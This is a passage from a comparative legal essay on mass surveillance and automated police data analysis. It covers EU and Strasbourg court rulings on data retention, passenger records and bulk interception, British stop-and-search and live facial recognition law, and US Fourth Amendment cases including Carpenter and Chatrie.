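| Countering a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited but renewable period |
| Fighting serious crime | Everyone's IP addresses, for a limited period; other traffic and location data only for particular groups or places |
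| Fighting crime in general | Subscribers' identity details; since 2024 also everyone's IP addresses, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |

Governments have an incentive to claim national security, the purpose in the top row. The law professor Pfeffer notes that the CJEU reads the term narrowly, to cover terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilise a country. Serious crime counts only as a matter of internal security. This distinction can limit the evidence available in serious criminal cases. In the 2022 Irish case where the court insisted on it, stored phone records had helped to convict a murderer.

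The exception for national security can also last a long time. France's highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that the terrorist threat justified storing everyone's records, and the government has since renewed the order from year to year. Germany had no such order. Its second storage law, passed in 2015, set periods of only four and ten weeks, but the CJEU held in 2022 that EU law did not allow it. The CJEU is therefore stricter on storage than the German constitutional court, which had been willing to accept six months.

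The comparison is less clear for automated analysis. French law let the government make phone companies run programs over their customers' connection data to look for signs of a terrorist threat. The CJEU allowed this in 2020, but only in response to a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only if a court or independent body can review the order. The criteria must be specific and reliable enough to pick out people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism, and a human must re-examine each hit before the authorities act on it. If other courts judge the threat as the French one did, a state could run a pattern search through nearly everybody's data without facts about any particular plot. The German court had refused to accept a general threat as grounds for the 2001 profile search.

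The 2024 ruling concerned much smaller offences. A French authority used IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to warn people who shared copyrighted films and music. Rights holders collected the addresses from file-sharing networks, and the authority asked internet providers for the subscribers' names. Under the 2020 grades, copyright infringement could not justify keeping everyone's addresses.

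The full court of the CJEU relaxed the rule. It held that storing IP addresses need not be a serious interference if providers separate them from other data so strictly that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a customer's private life. The authority could also obtain a customer's name without asking a judge, except when it wanted to link the same person to shared files for a third time, because by then the files' titles could reveal a good deal about that person. The judges worried that offences committed entirely online would otherwise go unpunished, since the IP address may be the only lead.

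This is consistent with proportionality, because the court requires a link only where the interference is serious. But the protection now depends on how a company arranges its databases, which customers can't check. Governments have noticed that the ruling leaves room to require data retention. In 2025 the parties in Germany's coalition agreed to make providers keep IP addresses for three months.

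### Everyone who takes a plane

A 2016 directive requires airlines to send the authorities their booking records, known as passenger name records, for every flight into or out of the EU. The records include names, travel dates, payment details and contact information. A national office, the passenger information unit, runs them through software before the plane lands or leaves. The software compares them with lists of wanted people and objects, and can also test them against criteria meant to identify travellers who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

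The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive and extended it to journeys within the EU, including those by means other than plane. The CJEU called the system "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), but upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly enough to comply with the Charter.

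In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU first went through the directive's list of booking details almost line by line. It read the payment entry as covering only payment for the ticket, and the contact entry as excluding friends who made the booking. It limited the open "general remarks" field to the few details about unaccompanied children that the directive gives as examples.

The judges then limited the purpose to terrorist offences and serious crime with an objective link, even an indirect one, to air travel. This reconciled a search of every passenger with their demand for a link. The link is between a type of crime and an activity, so a passenger is included in the search because she flies, much as a motorist has to show her licence because she drives.

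For the criteria that are meant to find unknown suspects, the court set stricter conditions than the German court did for police databases:

- Officials must fix the criteria in advance. They may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review.
- The criteria must aim specifically at people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, take account of evidence in a traveller's favour as well as against them, and not discriminate directly or indirectly.
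- An official must check each hit by hand, using objective standards that the member state has laid down.
- The traveller must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, in order to decide whether to sue. A court hearing the case must be able to examine both.

*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that the court based the limit on self-learning systems on the word "pre-determined" in the directive. A program that learned its weights from past cases may still satisfy that wording if officials then froze and approved it, because it no longer changes by itself. It is more doubtful that such a program satisfies the duty to explain it to a traveller.

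The system depends mostly on the manual check, because the software's flags are usually wrong. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the court recalled a European Commission finding that five out of six people flagged were flagged falsely. The Commission's 2020 review of the directive reports that the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and that officials passed 0.11 per cent of passengers to other authorities after checking the flags. Out of a million passengers, that is 5,900 flagged and 1,100 passed on. These figures count a hit as correct if an official upheld it, so they don't show how many of the 1,100 had done anything wrong.

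The CJEU accepted that so many false hits, and possible misses, limit the system's suitability. It did not find the system unsuitable, because the software had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. But it said that the system's suitability essentially depends on the manual check working properly. An official who clears most of the flagged names every day could easily become careless, and the ruling can require rules against this but can't ensure that officials pay attention.

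The court also limited how the authorities may keep and use passenger records after the flight. They may keep every passenger's records for six months, rather than the five years the directive had provided for. After that they may keep only the records of people about whom there is objective evidence of a risk, such as a hit that an official has confirmed. The police may look at a record after the journey only if there are new circumstances and objective evidence that either supports a reasonable suspicion against the passenger or shows that the data could help in a terrorism case. A court or independent authority must normally agree beforehand.

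For journeys inside the EU, a state may collect passenger data from all flights only while it has solid grounds to believe that it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must choose particular routes, airports or stations and have indications that justify the choice. Crowded stations would therefore not justify collecting the bookings of every train passenger in the country. The police could probably collect the bookings for Brandt's station once the informant had reported his threat. They could not use the data for immigration control.

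EDRi criticises the court for trusting the passenger information units to apply all these limits. It also doubts that any police database meets the condition of being non-discriminatory, because of how police forces compile their data. The limits share a practical weakness with the Swiss ruling on Lucerne, because an official who reads only the directive will find few of them there.

### What Strasbourg accepts and what it condemns

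The best-known ruling on mass surveillance by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg arose from Edward Snowden's disclosures. In 2013 Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency, revealed that its British partner, GCHQ, was tapping the cables that carry internet traffic in and out of Britain. The campaign group Big Brother Watch and others complained to the court.

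In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle. It described four stages, in which the agency collects and briefly keeps the traffic, filters it with search terms, has analysts read some of what remains, and then stores or shares the results. The judges considered the interference slight at the start, since the agency discards most messages before anyone sees them, and more serious at each later stage. They therefore required safeguards throughout. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, the agency must assess at every stage whether the step is necessary and proportionate, and someone independent must supervise the work and review it afterwards. The court did not require reasonable suspicion, because agencies use bulk interception largely to discover threats and people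 they don't yet know.

Britain still lost because a minister rather than an independent body had approved the warrants, the applications did not state the types of search term, and analysts could search for a named person without prior approval inside the agency. The Portuguese judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the ruling far too lenient and would have required suspicion of a person for any interception.

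Eleven years earlier the court had been much stricter about a power that affected far fewer people. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, a senior British police officer could designate an area if he considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism, and constables there could search anyone for items connected with terrorism. Successive authorisations had covered all of Greater London since 2001. In September 2003 officers near an arms fair searched Kevin Gillan, a student cycling to a protest, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist, whom they told to stop filming.

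In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found nothing wrong with this. The Strasbourg court disagreed in *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010). It held that the word "expedient" hardly limited the senior officer, and that the constable could act on a hunch, without reasonable grounds for suspicion or even any suspicion at all. This made it very hard for a person who complained to prove that the constable had used the power improperly.

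*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man who rode the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of his journey online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later, apparently using live face recognition. A Russian court fined him for not announcing his one-man demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society.

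### Do the three rulings fit together?

The Gillan and bulk interception rulings are consistent if the court's concern is officials' discretion and not suspicion as such. In 2012 the court rejected a complaint about searches of anyone in a designated part of Amsterdam, because several authorities had a say in the designation. In 2019 it ruled against a British power to question travellers at ports because of the long detentions, the limited access to a lawyer and the weak review, and said that the lack of a suspicion requirement would not have been enough on its own. On this reading, Gillan won because nobody controlled how the constable used the power, whereas bulk interception is acceptable if it is properly supervised at every stage.

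In *Glukhin*, the Moscow police had a factual reason to look for this particular man, who had broken a Russian rule in public, but they had no aim that could justify their methods. The case therefore gives little support to requiring suspicion before the state searches, though it does support the German and Austrian rule that highly intrusive methods need a serious purpose.

The rulings fit together less well in how they measure an intrusion. A cyclist whom an officer searches for twenty minutes knows about it and can complain, while someone whose emails GCHQ collects and discards doesn't know. The court is more lenient at this stage because the interference is slight, but it could equally be stricter because the interference is secret. In *Glukhin*, it examined how the cameras had affected the man police used them to find, but did not have to decide how they had affected the other passengers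 whose faces they scanned.

The two European courts have since moved closer together on phone records. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the Strasbourg court found that convicting a former judge with the help of records stored on the whole population violated the Convention, relying on the CJEU's rulings. The courts remain further apart on intelligence work. The CJEU requires a serious threat before the state may collect everyone's data, while the Strasbourg court accepts such collection under strict supervision.

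### Britain: suspecting a place instead of a person

Since Britain left the EU, new CJEU rulings no longer bind its courts. The Convention still does, through the Human Rights Act 1998.

In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets an officer search someone on the street for stolen goods or weapons if he has reasonable grounds to suspect that he will find them. Under the official code, the officer must actually hold that suspicion and have an objective basis for it. He can't base it on a person's race, age or appearance alone, or on the belief that some group is more likely to commit crimes.

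Several statutes make exceptions to the requirement of suspicion. An inspector who reasonably believes that serious violence may take place in an area can let officers search anyone there for weapons, usually for up to 24 hours. Since 2023, police have had a similar power against disruptive protests. Officers at ports, airports and international rail terminals may question travellers to find out whether they are terrorists, and police may stop any driver. After the *Gillan* ruling, Parliament replaced the power to search anyone where this was "expedient" with one that requires a senior officer to reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and to consider the searches necessary to prevent it.

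Except at borders and on the roads, these powers keep a threshold but apply it to a place rather than a person. The Supreme Court upheld the power aimed at preventing violence in 2015, partly because it was limited in time and space and because officers have to record their reasons. If the informant had reported Brandt's threat in London and a commander had taken it seriously, his officers could have searched every traveller on the concourse. German police would have to concentrate on Brandt and could search the others only under a power with its own conditions, such as that the station counts as a dangerous place. Researchers disagree about how much such searches find.

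### Data in bulk

Britain gives its most far-reaching data powers to the intelligence agencies rather than the ordinary police. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the agencies intercept communications, obtain communications data and hack equipment, all in bulk. It also lets them keep bulk personal datasets, which are mostly about people of no interest to them. Warrants for the first three powers must be needed at least partly for national security, but a warrant to keep a dataset can be justified by preventing or detecting serious crime alone. A minister issues each warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who has held high judicial office, must approve it. This "double lock" supplied the independent approval that the Strasbourg court later found missing from the older law.

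An analyst may examine the material only for operational purposes listed in the warrant, and needs a further warrant to read the messages of someone known to be in Britain. The threshold for targeting an individual therefore applies after collection, as in the German ruling on phone records, but a general statement of purpose is enough to begin examining the material.

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 loosened the regime by creating a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, for instance because they published the information themselves. A judicial commissioner can approve a whole category of such datasets, and the agency then decides for itself whether a new dataset belongs in that category. The government wanted this partly to train software on public data. This approach is almost the opposite of the German census judgment,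 which held that no personal data are insignificant once a computer can combine them.

The other change concerns internet connection records, which show the services a device has contacted. Companies may have to keep them for up to twelve months. The agencies, and the National Crime Agency in serious cases, may now run pattern searches on them to find unknown people who used particular services at particular times.

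### Faces in a crowd

The ordinary police have no comparable statute for live face recognition and have used it under their general common-law powers, data protection law and their own policies. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a watchlist and deletes the biometric data of people who don't match.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was probably within range of police facial recognition cameras twice, while shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that scanning him interfered with his private life even though his face matched nobody on the watchlist. The interference had no adequate basis in law because the force's rules left officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also never properly checked whether the software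 was biased by race or sex.

But the judges rejected his argument that the use was disproportionate, because they thought the effect on him was negligible and would not multiply it by the number of people in the same position. Judge Haas had taken the same view in a German dissent fourteen years earlier. This matters for automated analysis because a court that refuses to add up small burdens will rarely find a search of everyone excessive.

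Police forces rewrote their policies, and the claimants lost the next major challenge. Page counts it as the second in England and Wales in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, was near London Bridge in February 2024 when the Metropolitan Police's system matched him with a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued over the force's revised policy of September 2024.

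The policy allows police to use cameras at crime hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and in places where missing people are likely to be or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear. In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court found that these limits, together with rules on watchlists and approval by senior officers, prevented arbitrary use. It called the system "a far cry from the 'hunch' or 'professional intuition'" that had troubled the Strasbourg judges in *Gillan*. But it took its definition of arbitrariness from the House of Lords ruling in *Gillan*, whose result Strasbourg had rejected.

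The court decided only whether the rules confined officers' choices. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the arrests justified scanning hundreds of thousands of people. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the decision that an appeal was to follow.

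London police are expanding their use of live facial recognition. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is roughly one arrest for every 2,700 people. The force planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

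Big Brother Watch complains in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that face recognition has spread without any specific legislation. The government now agrees that legislation is needed. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, promised a law allowing officers to use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop police forces that break the rules.

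That threshold would exclude very little. In a busy part of London, a wanted person could almost always be present, so a court might have trouble finding a deployment that failed the proposed test. Much depends on details the government has not published. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics, supports the plan. But in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and which rules will be in the statute and which in a code of practice. In mid-November he was still waiting for the government to introduce its Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

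The Home Office is considering live face recognition at transport hubs for immigration enforcement (IBTimes UK, *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*, 2026). The CJEU's passenger ruling forbids EU states to use booking data for immigration enforcement. At the end of November the Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial that puts face recognition on the phones of 100 officers, according to the campaign group Privacy International (2026). Senior officers choose where to put a lamppost camera and the software checks everybody who passes, whereas an officer with a phone chooses whose face to check. Unless the rules require a reason for that choice, it can rest on the kind of hunch that the Strasbourg court condemned in *Gillan*.

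## The United States

The Fourth Amendment, which grew out of grievances against British officials in the 1760s, has banned unreasonable searches since 1791. It has done little to restrain police databases, because American courts rarely treated the use of existing records as a search. The Supreme Court narrowed that gap on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about the phone data of everyone near a bank robbery.

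### Messengers and customs officers

In 1763 a British secretary of state ordered his messengers to find the writers, printers and publishers of issue 45 of *The North Briton*, a satirical paper, and to seize their papers. The order named nobody, and lawyers called it a general warrant because the men who carried it could arrest and search whomever they suspected. The messengers searched at least five houses and arrested 49 people, most of them innocent, according to vLex's *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of*.

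The warrant against John Entick, a writer for another opposition paper, did name its target. In November 1762 four messengers spent four hours in his house, read his papers and took some away. A publisher had informed against him, so the government had grounds for suspicion, but the warrant covered all his books and papers. Entick sued for trespass, and Lord Camden ruled for him in 1765 in a judgment printed in Howell's State Trials as *Entick v. Carrington*. The government argued that ministers had long issued such warrants, that nobody had challenged them in court and that the state needed them. Camden replied that so large a power required an equally clear law: "If it is law, it will be found in our books." He found none, and he did not accept state necessity as a substitute.

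Camden also refused to save the power by adding safeguards such as an inventory or a witness, because for judges to do so would be "not judgment, but legislation". In 2023 the German Constitutional Court wrote temporary conditions for Hesse's software, which is roughly what he had refused to do. But Camden's reasoning offered little help against an official who learns things without entering or taking anything. For him, the wrong lay in entering the house and carrying off the papers, and he remarked that "the eye cannot by the laws of England be guilty of a trespass".

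Customs officers in colonial Massachusetts held writs of assistance, which let them enter any house by day to look for smuggled goods without asking a court each time. The writs expired six months after the death of the king who had issued them, so the officers needed new ones when George II died in 1760. Boston merchants opposed the new writs. Their lawyer, James Otis, argued in *Against Writs of Assistance* (1761) that the holder never had to report back and was accountable to nobody, but he lost the case.

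According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2*, senior customs officers in England ordinarily demanded the same grounds a justice would have required for a special warrant, and an officer who searched and found nothing had to pay damages. The power was therefore used more narrowly than the law allowed, as in Hesse two and a half centuries later. This restraint did not reassure the colonists, and their resistance spread when customs officers sought more writs after 1767.

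The Fourth Amendment addresses both complaints. It requires warrants to be based on probable cause, which rules out searches on a whim, and to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized, which rules out taking everything.

### Probable cause and reasonable suspicion

Probable cause means a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime is in the place the police want to search. The Supreme Court has never put a percentage on it. Because the test is about where the evidence is, the owner of the place need not be a suspect. In 1978 the court let police search the office of a student newspaper for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked officers, although nobody at the paper had done anything wrong. The following year it considered a case in which Illinois police with a warrant for a tavern and its bartender had also searched the customers, and ruled that merely being near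 a suspect does not give the police grounds to search someone.

The lower standard, reasonable suspicion, comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). According to Citizendium's *Terry v. Ohio*, a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, saw two men in October 1963 walk past a jewellery shop window, one at a time, about a dozen times, and then talk to a third man. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, patted down their clothes and found revolvers. McFadden lacked probable cause, but the court upheld his search by eight votes to one, according to Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*. Under the ruling, an officer may briefly stop a person if specific facts, and reasonable inferences from them, point to crime, and may pat down the person's outer clothing if the facts suggest a weapon. William O. Douglas dissented, objecting that police could now do on their own what no judge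 could have authorised on the same facts.

McFadden acted before anyone had robbed the shop, so *Terry* partly fills the role that the concept of danger has in German police law. The United States has no comparable body of law on averting danger, and the reason for a stop usually concerns a crime, even if it is only planned.

### When the police may stop everyone

The Supreme Court has allowed some stops without suspicion. In 1976 it approved an immigration checkpoint on the motorway near San Diego. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) it approved roadblocks where officers looked at every driver for signs of drunkenness. At the only checkpoint Michigan had operated, 126 vehicles passed, the average delay was about 25 seconds and police arrested two drivers. The judges weighed the deaths that drunk drivers cause against a very short delay. They also valued the rule that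 officers could not choose whom to stop, which gave the roadblocks the even-handedness that Harcourt and Meares admire in random searches.

In 1998 Indianapolis police tried the same method against drugs, setting up six roadblocks and leading a drug-sniffing dog around each car. They stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, according to the ACLU of Indiana, whose predecessor sued on behalf of two motorists. That is about nine arrests per hundred cars, more than five times the rate in Michigan. The court nevertheless ruled against the city by six votes to three in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000).

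The difference was that Michigan wanted to get dangerous drivers off the road, whereas Indianapolis wanted evidence of ordinary crime. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2000), refused to accept stops based on the "generalized and ever-present possibility" that any motorist might have committed an offence. She made an exception for emergencies, including a suitably limited roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. American police could therefore probably block the roads to the station and check every car on the Friday morning when Brandt sets out with his rucksack.

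Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He argued that the purpose of the stops should not matter because they were brief, officers could not choose whom to stop, and nothing showed that the dog made the stops longer. The purpose does make little difference to the driver, but O'Connor's answer was that such stops could become a routine part of life for everyone if the police could make them without suspicion to look for ordinary crime.

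The same idea governs searches that serve what American lawyers call special needs, meaning aims beyond normal law enforcement. On this basis the Supreme Court has allowed drug tests for railway workers after accidents and random tests for school athletes. In 2001 it rejected a program in which a public hospital in Charleston tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police, because the immediate aim was to collect evidence for them.

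*Edmond* requires suspicion because the state is doing police work. German law is almost the opposite, since a more important police aim can justify a weaker factual basis. If American courts applied the *Edmond* rule to database searches, most of the 12,000 searches a year that Hesse's police ran to prevent future offences would be legally doubtful. But the rule applies only to searches and seizures under the Fourth Amendment.

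### Why a query usually isn't a search

Until 1967 the court mostly asked whether officials had physically intruded on private property, an approach close to Camden's. That year it ruled that the FBI had searched a man by recording his calls with a device outside a telephone box, and the test became whether the state had intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

People can lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information by sharing it with someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no such expectation in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and so taken the risk that the bank might pass it to the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this third-party rule, investigators could get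 many records about people without probable cause, usually with only a subpoena.

Records already in government hands have had even less protection. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that an officer who ran a car's number plate through a police computer had not searched anyone. In 2010 another appeals court held that repeatedly comparing a man's lawfully taken DNA profile with new crime scene samples was not a further search. The reasoning is that a person's privacy in a record ends when the state lawfully obtains it. German judges start from the opposite assumption, that each new use of a record needs a justification.

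In a related line of cases, courts have held that a drug dog's sniff is not a search because it reveals only something illegal. Some scholars extend this argument to software.

### From a car to a whole city

In 1983, the Supreme Court held that police had not conducted a search when they followed a car on public roads with the help of a simple beeper. It began to move away from that position in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. All nine justices found a search. Five relied on the fact that officers had attached a device to the car, and an overlapping group of five thought the long tracking itself invaded the suspect's privacy.

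In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained phone company records that placed Timothy Carpenter near several robberies. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that getting seven days or more of such records was a search, and that the third-party rule did not apply. The majority reasoned that people do not choose to give a phone company a record of their movements in the way they choose to give a bank a cheque. It also noted that phone records let police cheaply reconstruct anyone's past movements, including those of people whom nobody suspected at the time.

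The federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and neighbouring states applied this to aerial photography in 2021. For six months in 2020, planes had photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore once a second, for up to twelve hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but the company that ran the planes kept the pictures for 45 days, so analysts could follow a dot from a shooting to a front door and then use street cameras to identify the person. The judges held, by eight votes to seven, that accessing the pictures was a search that required a warrant. The dissenters thought that dots in public places revealed too little to count as a search. The majority replied that people could usually be identified from their movements over time, because most people go home at night.

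### Everyone near the bank

In May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of 195,000 dollars. Witness accounts and camera footage suggested he was talking on a phone, but after more than three weeks the police still had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google had this data because hundreds of millions of users had switched on Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, writes that such warrants "reverse the logic of most investigations", because the police start from a place and work back to a person. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

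The warrant had three steps. Google first supplied location data, without names, for 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had gone over two hours, including outside the circle. The police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area immediately afterwards.

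The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. Location History was more precise than the records in *Carpenter*. It was accurate to about 20 metres and could show which floor of a building someone was on. Users also consulted it as a private diary. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to reveal much. Kagan answered that even one trip, to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, can be private, and that a two-hour limit does not really constrain officials who can choose any two hours from a record of everything. She added that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property.

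The court did not decide whether the police had sufficient grounds. It sent that question back to the appeals court, which must examine probable cause and the precision of the warrant at each step. Chatrie argues that the first step was like a general warrant, because nobody had any reason to suspect most of the 19. The government says there was probable cause to believe that Google held information that would help to solve the crime. The older precedents support the government if Google's database is like the newspaper's office, which the police may search for evidence without suspecting the people in it, but they support Chatrie if the 19 are like the customers in the tavern, because being near the crime is not enough. In 2024, another federal appeals court had held that geofence warrants are general warrants and always unconstitutional.

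The newspaper comparison seems the better one for the first step, provided that the area and time are small and there is evidence that the offender had a phone. It works less well for the second and third steps, where officers pick particular people. The warrant said only that they would "attempt" to narrow the list and gave no useful criteria for doing so. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, would have found these steps unlawful. She pointed out that the police first asked for the further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A company therefore did the checking that the amendment assigns to a judge. For three of the nine people the police settled on, the data showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. If the appeals court agrees with her, American law will come close to a graded rule, under which police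 need a reason to search the whole group and then a separate reason for each person they single out.

Chatrie may gain nothing from the decision, because judges usually admit evidence from a defective warrant if officers relied on it in good faith, and the lower courts had already applied this exception to him. For that reason Samuel Alito, in dissent, called the decision a mere advisory opinion. He added that Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. But other firms also hold location data. His stronger objection is that nobody now knows where the third-party rule ends. Bank records reveal visits to doctors and donations to churches, and police still need no warrant for them. Alito asks whether police need one for Amazon purchases or Google searches, and the majority does not answer.

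### Buying data and joining it

*Chatrie* also leaves open whether an agency needs a warrant for data it buys. Many phone apps pass location records to brokers, who sell them to the government and other customers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it had bought. The agency had allowed its staff to search such data for devices in the United States five times in two and a half years. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without following the department's privacy rules.

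The agencies can argue that anyone may buy this data and that they force nobody to hand it over. *Chatrie* weakens this argument. If using an app does not mean sharing one's movements with the world, a broker's sale of the data should not end the user's privacy in it. However, Kagan at one point described the intrusion as police "demand" for the information, and an agency that buys data does not demand it. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have forbidden such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

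Joining records the government already holds raises an even larger question, because neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* clearly applies. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records between them. The following month Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a platform to help it choose whom to deport and track who has left. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, which shows ICE officers possible targets on a map and scores how reliable each address is. Some of the addresses come from the health department, which runs the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

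People who challenge such exchanges rely mostly on statutes. When ICE asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000, the lawsuits mainly concerned a law that keeps tax records secret but makes exceptions for criminal investigations. One federal judge refused in May 2025 to block the arrangement, and another halted the transfers that November. The broader Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share files, but it lets them share files for "routine uses" they announce in advance and exempt many law enforcement records. Congress can also repeal it, unlike a constitutional rule.

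### One question or several

Suppose an American officer hears the vague rumour from the bar and searches her department's files for people linked to both explosives and hired vans. The Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant, danger or suspicion for this, because the police already have the files. The results include the chemistry teacher who reported the break-in. Officers may ring her headmaster, because asking questions is not a search either. They do not need a reason connected to the teacher until they want to stop her in the street or look inside her home.

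To ask a company which phones were near the station on three particular evenings, the officer needs a judge's approval and probable cause, and a rumour in a bar would hardly be enough. German police must also normally get a judge's order to collect such data from phone companies. But once the data are in the pool, police in North Rhine-Westphalia can analyse them on the basis of an identifiable danger without going back to a judge.

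American judges ask only whether there was a search, and if there was none, the constitution sets no further limit. One advantage over the German scale is that even a small search counts as a search. The police in *Chatrie* could not defend themselves by saying that they had taken only two hours of location data, whereas a German court would treat a brief and narrow analysis as a light interference and accept a weaker reason for it. The German scale also makes the gravity of the offence decisive, while American police can get a warrant for petty crimes as well as murders.

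The disadvantage of the American approach is that so much depends on whether something counts as a search. A search usually requires a warrant, and judges can hardly demand one every time an officer looks up a number plate, so they have a strong motive not to call such things searches. The German court can treat every automated analysis as an interference with people's rights, because a light interference needs only a modest justification. It can therefore set conditions for things that American judges have no occasion to examine, such as which files the software combines, whether it learns from them and whether it scores people.

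The nearest American equivalent is the idea in *Jones* and *Carpenter* that a complete record of someone's movements reveals more than any single sighting. The idea is not specific to phones or cars, but American courts have applied it mainly to movements. So if a noise complaint, an accident report and a seized phone together reveal a man's affair, the law still treats them as three separate records that the police already had.

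## Is anyone searched when only a machine looks?

Software that searches a large pool of data discards the records of nearly everyone in it. In her dissent on the 2001 profile search, Judge Haas thought the search did not affect the rights of people whose data the computer deleted at once. If she was right, automated analysis burdens only the people it reports, and the police can justify it person by person. Otherwise, each query is a state measure against everyone on file, and the state has to give a reason for it.

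### The case that nobody is searched

The shortest argument for Haas's side comes from Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency was intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Days later, in the *Washington Post* article *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), Posner wrote that machines cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and processing data, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought the computers even protected privacy, since they sift out most messages before an officer can read them. On this view, a person loses privacy only when another person learns something about her, so a letter stays private when a sorting machine reads the postcode.

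The law professor Orin Kerr turned a similar idea into a legal test in *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005). Under his test, police who hold a suspect's computer search it when the data, or information about the data, appear before a person, for example on a screen. Computers copy and move data all the time, so searches would be everywhere if every such step counted as one. The test also restrains the police, because an officer who opens one file has searched only what he saw and needs a justification for whatever he opens next.

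American courts reached a related result with dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), drug agents in New York held an airline passenger's suitcase for 90 minutes so that a dog could smell it. The Supreme Court thought this was too long, but said the sniff itself was not a search, because it discloses only whether the bag contains drugs. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), one policeman wrote Roy Caballes a warning for speeding while another led a dog around his car. The dog reacted, and the officers found marijuana in the boot. Six of the eight justices who took part upheld the sniff, reasoning that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband.

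The dog cases justify fewer kinds of automated analysis than Posner's argument does. His argument covers any data that a program discards before a human sees them, whatever they contain. The dog cases depend on the target being illegal, and most facts in a police database involve nothing illegal. It is legal to hire a van, to visit a station three evenings in a row and to know someone who knows Brandt. A program that reports people for these things reveals lawful behaviour to an officer, which a perfect drug dog never does.

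### Lessig's worm

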